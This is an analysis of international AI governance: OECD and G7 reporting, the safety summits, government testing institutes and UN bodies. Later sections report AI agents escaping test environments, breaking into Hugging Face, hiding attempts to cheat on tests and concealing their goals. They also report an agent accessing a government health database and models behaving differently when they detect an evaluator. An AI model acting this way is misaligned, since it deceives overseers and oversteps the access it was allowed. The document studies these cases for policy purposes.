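The most substantial safety work now associated with GPAI began in the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. At their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, G7 leaders started a process that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and marking AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor how the code is used. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* describes a trial with 20 organisations from ten countries. After the trial, the OECD opened a public reporting framework in February 2025.

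The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Organisations explained how they test for risks, secure their systems, handle incidents, label AI content and invest in safety research. Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, combines tick-boxes with written answers and adds questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Any organisation can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the Recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so its developers cannot take part.

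The OECD's register contains 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |

The number of French organisations reporting rose from none to ten in the year that France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so diplomatic encouragement probably matters a good deal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Google appears to have done so too. Meta and xAI did not report in either year. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea also reported, and its 2025 report was 14 pages long. Anthropic's was ten pages, according to the appendix to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest independent study so far.

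When version 2.0 opened, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. Only about 20 of them had submitted reports by 19 November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. The OECD will include reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

### Who checks the answers

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest to the accuracy of their own answers. The secretariat confirms that each organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

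The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or for acting contrary to its report. No one is assigned to look for such cases, so their discovery depends on journalists, researchers or whistleblowers. The penalty is the loss of a logo and a listing on a website, which would not much deter a company with a commercial reason to mislead.

Organisations must report at least once every 12 months. This is the easiest rule to check, because the OECD only has to compare dates, yet it seems to have had little force. By 19 November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations from the first year had passed that limit without a new report, and their old reports were still on the register. The change to version 2.0 may excuse some of the delay. The rule on accuracy would be harder to enforce, because the OECD would need investigators.

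### What studies of the reports found

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available in November 2025, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the people involved. They found most answers in the reports "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most also didn't distinguish their current practices from their plans. Organisations were often asked whether they did something but not how, which partly explains these shortcomings.

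Reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some leading developers had the staff to answer fully but relied on links to documents they had published elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether an outsider has audited any part of a report, who did it and what they found. This would be a modest step towards verification and would not require the OECD to hire inspectors.

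*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports, was more favourable. It reports that developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safety measures, and that several participants found that writing the report clarified who was responsible for what inside their organisation. Participants get this second benefit even if nobody else believes their answers, and it may be the main benefit for a small company.

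Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that a ranking would penalise honesty. They have a point, because as long as nobody checks the answers, a company that admits to weaknesses would rank below one that hides them. But this is also a reason to check the answers, which would make a ranking much fairer.

The second round of reporting has more precise information about AI agents. Of 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of the 26 described specific practices for identifying risks. Only eight said they assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model. These figures are self-reported, but they could help a government decide what to ask companies next.

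It is also hard to tell whether the code changes anyone's behaviour. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that the first reports already cited EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. CeSIA, a French safety organisation, later compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that 80 percent of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and that 58 percent of those questions align strongly or partially with the rules. A company that sells in Europe may therefore be reporting work that the law already requires.

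### Counting accidents

The OECD's work on incidents is closer to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could safely develop together. In May 2024 the OECD published definitions that separate an AI incident, which has led to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly do so. Its AI Incidents Monitor collects cases, mostly from news coverage. A partnership with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority extended the monitor to Arabic, according to the OECD's *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*.

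The monitor has kept up with frontier AI. An entry from October 2026 covers AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that escaped their testing environments, and the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* used it in December to argue that governments cannot wait for reliable estimates of risk. But because the monitor relies on the press, it includes an accident only after someone has made it public. It misses failures that a laboratory has kept to itself, which are the kind Washington and Beijing would each most want to know about.

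### Meetings, members and the American position

After the merger, GPAI's ministers met in Belgrade in December 2024 and in Paris in early 2025, and its Plenary held its fifth meeting in June 2026. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined at the ministers' meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the EU. The co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) lists plans for data on computing capacity and investment, a policy toolkit for governments, more participation in the Hiroshima reports, and studies of AI agents and of AI in agriculture. It records no agreed limit on AI development and no plan to verify what companies report.

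Some of this work has since appeared. The OECD presented the first release of the toolkit in June, and in September it published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), a paper based on interviews with organisations that use agents.

AP's *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations* (2026) reported that President Trump had ordered a withdrawal from dozens of international bodies, but the United States was still on the partnership's member list months later, in mid-2026. There is little on the public record about what American officials want from the merged partnership. The simplest explanation for their staying is that membership costs almost nothing and the consensus rule lets the United States block whatever it dislikes.

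### A verdict on both periods

GPAI has helped governments talk about AI in the same terms and see more of what companies say about themselves, but the credit belongs largely to others. The OECD wrote the principles and definitions before the merger, and the G7 commissioned the reporting framework. GPAI itself contributed applied research before 2024 and has since given governments outside the OECD a place in the OECD's AI work. The merger gave GPAI steadier funding and a clearer role.

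Members did not agree in either period to limit what they or their companies may build, or to let anyone check what they build. The shared vocabulary could still help states reach such an agreement, because they need a common definition of an incident before they can usefully exchange reports of one. But the common terms have so far developed mostly among governments that already trusted one another. China takes part in UN discussions of AI, which include far more countries, but it has had no vote on the OECD's definitions.

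The best evidence that the OECD influences national law is its definition of an AI system. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use the definition in laws or guidance, and the EU's AI Act repeats most of the wording. But the EU takes part in the OECD's work and was still negotiating the Act when the OECD revised its definition in November 2023, so each may have borrowed from the other.

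Successive drafts of a law could settle such a question if they showed lawmakers replacing their own text with the OECD's and citing the OECD as the reason. Evidence of influence on safety would have to concern duties as well as definitions. A good example would be a country that adhered to the Recommendation and then required developers to build in a means of shutdown, when similar countries that had not adhered had no such requirement. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could favour companies with good Hiroshima reports when they buy AI. If a company lost a contract because of a poor report, that would be better evidence of influence than another declaration by ministers.

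## The AI safety summits and the network of government testing institutes

The United States and China have endorsed the same warning about frontier AI, though GPAI had no part in it. The warning came from the first of four AI summits, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

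The governments' promises were much milder than the warning. They resolved to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. They said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Signing did not require China to give anyone access to a laboratory.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies discussed testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in the group. Four developers agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

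### What each summit kept and dropped

| Summit | Who signed | Main promise on safety | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Study frontier risks together and act "as appropriate" | |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies separately | Companies set their own risk limits and publish safety plans | China's signature |
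| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Make AI safe and trustworthy, in general terms | The warning of catastrophe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Recognise the importance of security and voluntary measures | The word "safety" |

The strongest promises at the summits came from companies. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not stay below it, it would not develop or deploy the model. The 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, agreed to publish their plans before the Paris summit, but nobody had the job of checking whether they kept to their limits.

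Governments promised less at Seoul. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. A larger group of ministers, again without China, planned to develop proposals on severe risks in time for the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

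The Paris statement included no such proposals. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists its five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but added no limits. The United States and Britain did not sign, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, while the British government complained that the text did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity on governance.

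Both countries returned to the list of endorsers in New Delhi, at the first of the summits held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The New Delhi Declaration had 91 endorsements by 24 February (IANS, 2026, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). Russia and Ukraine endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel.

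The declaration's wording helps explain why they could agree. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". At Bletchley, governments had called a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they referred to "potential security aspects" and said only that understanding them "remains important". *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) describes two new voluntary commitments by companies, to share evidence on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Both are useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

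The change of government in Washington in January 2025 and the hosts' priorities probably did more to weaken the summit texts than the growing number of countries that had to agree on them. A fairly broad group, including the United States and China, had signed the starkest warning of all at Bletchley. India wanted poorer countries to get access to AI, which is a reasonable goal for a summit but leaves less room for discussing frontier AI.

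### A shared account of the evidence

Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which has kept its original subject. It reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the UK provides the secretariat, and about 100 experts contribute. A panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the content. They do not recommend policies. The process resembles that of the climate panel that Canada and France first had in mind as a model for GPAI, except that governments do not approve the text line by line. The UN has since created its own scientific panel on AI.

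The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It found that twelve companies had published or updated Seoul-type safety plans in 2025, but that most risk management was still voluntary and there was little evidence of how well it worked in practice. Because every known safety measure can fail, the report describes combining several, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output and monitoring its use. It also found that testing before release had become harder, partly because some models can tell a test from ordinary use.

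That last finding complicates any agreement that relies on tests. If a model behaves better when it detects an evaluator, two governments could run the same test honestly and both wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

The report is the best example so far of rivals sharing a view of the danger, which the two-state game suggests they need before they can cooperate. China nominated an expert to the panel for the first edition. But according to Bengio, the United States backed the first edition and declined to back the second. American researchers still contributed, so the loss was more political than scientific, but it weakens the case that the report represents the views of the governments whose beliefs matter most.

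### The institutes and their joint tests

The smaller group from Bletchley's second day turned into a network of government institutes that test AI. The group's ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and the institutes held their first joint meeting in San Francisco that November. The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China was not a founding member, and in February 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

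The members have run several joint tests, mainly to find out whether different institutes can measure the same thing in the same way.

| Exercise | What they tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, led by the US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, made-up answers and several languages | Small differences in method can change the scores |
| First half of 2025 | Two open-weight models, with over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages | Safety measures hold up better in some languages than in others, and automated graders are not equally reliable in all of them |
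| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaking sensitive data, fraud and cyberattack | Mostly how to run such tests, since the methods were still new |

In the language exercise, the institutes translated harmful requests into languages including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, then had both a language model and human reviewers judge the answers. The requests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. A country that tested a model only in English could easily overestimate how safe it was in other languages. The institutes found that they needed translations suited to each culture and clearer instructions for the reviewers.

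Agents are harder to score, because one that leaks no confidential data may have protected it or may have failed to open the file. The United States was not among the nine participants in that exercise, although American companies make most of the leading agents.

These tests fall far short of inspection. The first two used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the institutes did not need developers to give them access. The British and American institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Those joint tests required voluntary agreements with the companies and close trust between two allied governments.

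Since then, the British and American institutes and the network have all dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's new name suits the joint tests its members were already running. It also lowers expectations, because an institute can measure a model without having to decide whether it is safe enough to release.

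Governments have also made smaller agreements alongside the network. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Frontier risk returned to the diplomatic texts on 9 November 2026, when President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list stayed open, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration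 on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

Developers promised to disclose the abilities and known risks of their models. They also promised to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence repeats the qualifier "as appropriate". They promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise goes further than a check before release, since a model can cause an accident while it is still inside the company.

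Governments and companies agreed to share timely information about serious incidents and early signs of danger. For now this means strengthening existing channels and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promised to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could be very important because the arrangement has no inspectors.

The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so in those respects it is weaker than the companies' commitments at Seoul. CeSIA, the French safety organisation, complained that it was ineffective (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French and Dutch copies list "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy omits it, so governments may not have agreed even on the wording about checks.

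The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. In December, however, Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

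### Could a test written by allies bind rivals?

The reasons for starting with a small group are largely practical. Allies can share the testing techniques that Bucknall and colleagues thought risky to share with rivals. The joint tests took several rounds just to sort out translation and grading, and that work would go slowly with 91 delegations. A small group can settle the method first and invite others once it works. Its members can also require the test for models sold in their markets, which would reach Chinese companies without an agreement with Beijing. Zhipu AI's signature at Seoul suggests that some of those companies would cooperate.

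The objection is that the group leaves out China, the state that matters most. Tests among allies do nothing to reassure American officials about what China is doing. The Paris Call has an even bigger gap, because neither of the two leading countries signed it. The participation of OpenAI and Anthropic makes up for some of this, but a company cannot commit its government, and it may drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead.

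China also has reason to distrust tests that its rivals write. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its tests, agents built on one of these models were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. The measurements may well be right, but Chinese officials are unlikely to see the institute as neutral.

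Rivals could probably accept a shared testing method much sooner than access to each other's models. Chinese and American institutes could run the same published test on the same open-weight model and compare the results without revealing anything about their own laboratories. If the scores matched, they could take the method to the International Organization for Standardization, where both countries already take part in work on AI standards. Testing an unreleased Chinese or American model would again risk revealing information about the laboratory that built it, and no joint exercise has yet come close to doing that.

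The UK now has a chance to try the easier part. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government is putting this ahead of a domestic AI law. The G20 includes both the United States and China. It could easily agree on another set of principles, but they would probably resemble the New Delhi text. A single test that both countries helped to write would be more useful, even if it covered only models that anyone can already download.

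## The United Nations: a scientific panel, a dialogue and a call for oversight

GPAI was modelled on the UN's climate panel, and the UN has since set up an AI panel that follows that model more closely. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. It committed them to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

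Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed an advisory body on AI the year before. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit its final report with helping to bring about both the panel and the Dialogue. Their organisation had urged the advisory body to propose such a panel, so they aren't neutral. The final report came out only three days before governments adopted the Compact, so the advisory body probably had most of its influence earlier, through its interim report of December 2023.

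### What the two bodies may do

Governments took another eleven months to settle the details. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They write one summary report a year, and shorter briefs when they think a subject needs one. Their work has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can report that a safety measure often fails but can't recommend banning models that rely on it. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand records from a company or enter a laboratory.

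Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet at the Dialogue for at most two days a year. They can discuss almost any aspect of civilian AI, and two co-chairs write a summary. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and GDN Online reported that its purpose was discussion rather than a treaty.

The second meeting, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also use that review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, so the panel's members could lose their mandate well before their terms end in February 2029.

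Neither body may deal with military AI. Neither has its own budget, because the resolution requires the UN to support them "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions from states, foundations and companies. Donors must agree to have their gifts made public, a sensible precaution because the panel is supposed to assess some of the likely donors' products. GPAI's experience suggests that voluntary funding may also be unreliable.

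### Who sits on the panel, and who voted against it

Guterres picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and the General Assembly then appointed them. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. American and Chinese nationals can therefore fill at most four seats together, although their countries lead in frontier AI. This stops either country from dominating the panel, but it also somewhat limits what the panel knows about the most capable models.

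The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote when the names of the 40 proposed panel members came before the Assembly in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American representative calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to its core missions and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would determine economic and strategic competition.

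The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The Inquirer reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said managed a large state-owned bank.

China's representative asked the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI. This request is popular among developing countries and has little to do with the risks of frontier AI.

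### How it differs from the climate panel

People often compare the new panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both summarise research and neither makes policy, but governments have different amounts of control over them.

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Governments help to define them | Experts choose, within a broad mandate |
| Drafts | Governments review them and approve the summary for policymakers | Experts have the final say |
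| Rules of procedure | All member governments decide | The founding resolution leaves them open |
| Time for each assessment | Six to seven years | One year |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains how this came about. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say over nominations, while rich countries opposed any channel for political influence. The negotiators couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they settled for a vague resolution.

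Governments agreed more easily that technology companies should have no influence over the panel, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Governments also wanted to limit UN staff to practical support, because UN agencies compete with one another for money and a role in AI.

Oweke argues that a panel of this kind must leave scientists free to report what governments would prefer not to hear, but must also involve governments, which may otherwise ignore its work. A great advantage of the climate panel's slow approval process is that governments have accepted the wording by the time a report appears.

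In the two-state game, each government needs to know what the other believes about the risk of catastrophe. If the American and Chinese governments had both approved a sentence about the chance of losing control of AI, each would have learned something about the other's view. A report by independent experts may persuade both governments, but it doesn't show either one that the other is persuaded.

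The panel's independence still seems the better choice. A government that voted against appointing the experts would hardly have approved their summary, and it could have held up the text for months. The panel's weak point is that it lacks rules for writing reports, weighing evidence and handling disagreement. At the appointment vote, Britain urged the new members to agree on such rules and publish them. Without them, a government that dislikes a finding can more easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few people.

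### A brief on agents that escaped a test

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The report warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either through human misuse or by acting on its own, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's information office for western Europe (UNRIC).

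The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September and dealt with an incident during a test by OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents got out of their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Some of them hid their attempts to cheat on the tests.

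The experts concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. Researchers call this misalignment. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and leads the International AI Safety Report, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

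The panel was more cautious about remedies. It called for developers to adapt their safety measures to agents, and reviewed existing practices in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, warned that even these might not be enough as agents become harder to monitor. Because of the ban on prescriptions, the experts can describe incident reporting in aviation in such a brief but cannot tell governments to require it of AI companies.

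Still, the panel gave every government the same account of a serious accident about two months after it ended. The climate panel's procedures would not have allowed it to report that quickly. Oweke points out that the briefs, because they are produced so fast, receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel also works from existing research, so it could have said little about an accident that a company had kept secret.

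### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

Two days after the brief, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI is a matter of international security because it spreads expertise that people can use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

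Four guests from outside government spoke first: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what three of them wanted.

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements that promote AI which is safe by design |
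| Altman | Common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warning others of threats |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems through which states could evaluate frontier models |

Bengio is not allowed to prescribe policy as a panel member, but he evidently felt free to do so as a speaker. The requests overlap considerably, especially on incidents. Altman also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them.

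There are reasons to discount what the two executives said. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that both their companies released new models in the week after the executives first called for companies to "pace the frontier". Common standards can also favour the companies that help write them. But a firm that only wanted to avoid regulation would probably not ask the Security Council for more of it, and incident reports would expose OpenAI more than most firms.

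The governments disagreed about who should make the rules. Michael Kratsios, who in 2020 had insisted that GPAI should not make policy, again spoke for the United States and said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had gone further the day before, when he told the General Assembly that his government would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also said that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, a claim close to the relative-gains argument.

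*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, summarizes the other permanent members' positions. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN and build a global system for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary said governments must make sure AI is safe and companies are transparent, and that people will get the full benefit of AI only once regulation is in place. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity, equal weight on development and security, and AI that benefits humanity. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

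Fu's statement was friendlier to the UN than Kratsios's, but China risks little by supporting cooperation in general terms while the United States refuses. We can't tell from the statement whether China would let foreigners examine a Chinese model. Russia's position would rule out most international oversight too, though it attracted less attention than the American one.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on states against their will, as it did when it ordered inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War. But the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, are permanent members and can veto any resolution that would bind them. Britain's plan to work through the G20 in 2027 avoids the veto and the dispute over the UN's mandate, but Trump's objection would still apply because he opposed global control of AI by anyone.

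### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

In September, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a special AI safety summit that the UN and the government of Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, he added a deadline, urging states to develop the framework within a year and to back it with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety organisations and universities attended, according to 谭 (2026) in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

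As a starting point, the UN secretary-general suggested that countries agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The full framework would add transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot afford to do this themselves. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

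Guterres had spoken in favour of an AI agency like the IAEA in 2023. In Bridgetown he asked for oversight in general, which leaves open the difficult question of who would have access to which laboratories.

The timetable looks very optimistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work. Under the UN's existing process, governments will look for "common understandings" around May 2027, which would leave six months to turn them into a framework with independent oversight. Governments could open separate negotiations, but they took eleven months to agree on a panel that has no powers.

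Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, the host, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said it should be a condition of sale. She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. In a video message, President Macron proposed that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 18 national leaders backed the Call by then, twice as many as on the day after its launch.

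These ideas don't need American consent, which is a big advantage. Barbados is too small a market to impose such terms alone, but a large group of buyers might manage it. But a kill switch for customers would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents escaped from a company's own test. Market rules don't cover models that aren't for sale, and some of the worst accidents may involve such models.

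The summit's formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips and an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. As at New Delhi, access to AI took up much of the meeting, although its nominal subject was safety. Access and safety overlap, since models are often less safe in languages that their developers neglected, and local testers are most likely to notice these problems.

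### China's proposed organisation

China has also proposed a body outside the UN panel and Dialogue, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang put it forward at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials said they were considering Shanghai for the headquarters and would work out the details with countries that wanted to join. President Xi also promoted the idea at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. At that stage it was still a proposal and had no inspection powers.

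China presents the organisation as an addition to the UN's work. It supported the UN panel and Dialogue in the action plan it published alongside Li's speech, and later voted to appoint the panel's members. A body that spread technology and training would also fill a gap, because the panel and the Dialogue have no money to do this.

The new organisation could be seen as a competitor because of who would run it. The country that founds an organisation and hosts its staff usually has a large influence on its agenda, and governments with few diplomats to spare may have to choose between meetings in Shanghai and Geneva. Western governments can hardly object to this in principle, since the OECD wrote its AI definitions in Paris without a Chinese vote. A good test would be whether the new organisation adopts the UN panel's findings or commissions its own.

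The organisation would probably do little for safety between the rivals. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, so the United States was never likely to join. Like the network of testing institutes, the organisation would then be missing one of the two leading countries, in this case the United States.

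### Is the UN too slow?

The usual complaint about the UN is that it is slow, and the dates support this. The panel's preliminary report came 21 months after the Compact, and governments had not yet agreed on any rule for AI developers. A small group can move faster, as the Paris Call showed.

But most of the delay came from the negotiations. Once governments had appointed the experts and left them alone, the panel produced a report and a brief within eight months. This is a good reason to give the UN tasks that experts can carry out under a standing mandate, and not to rely on it where 193 governments must approve each step.

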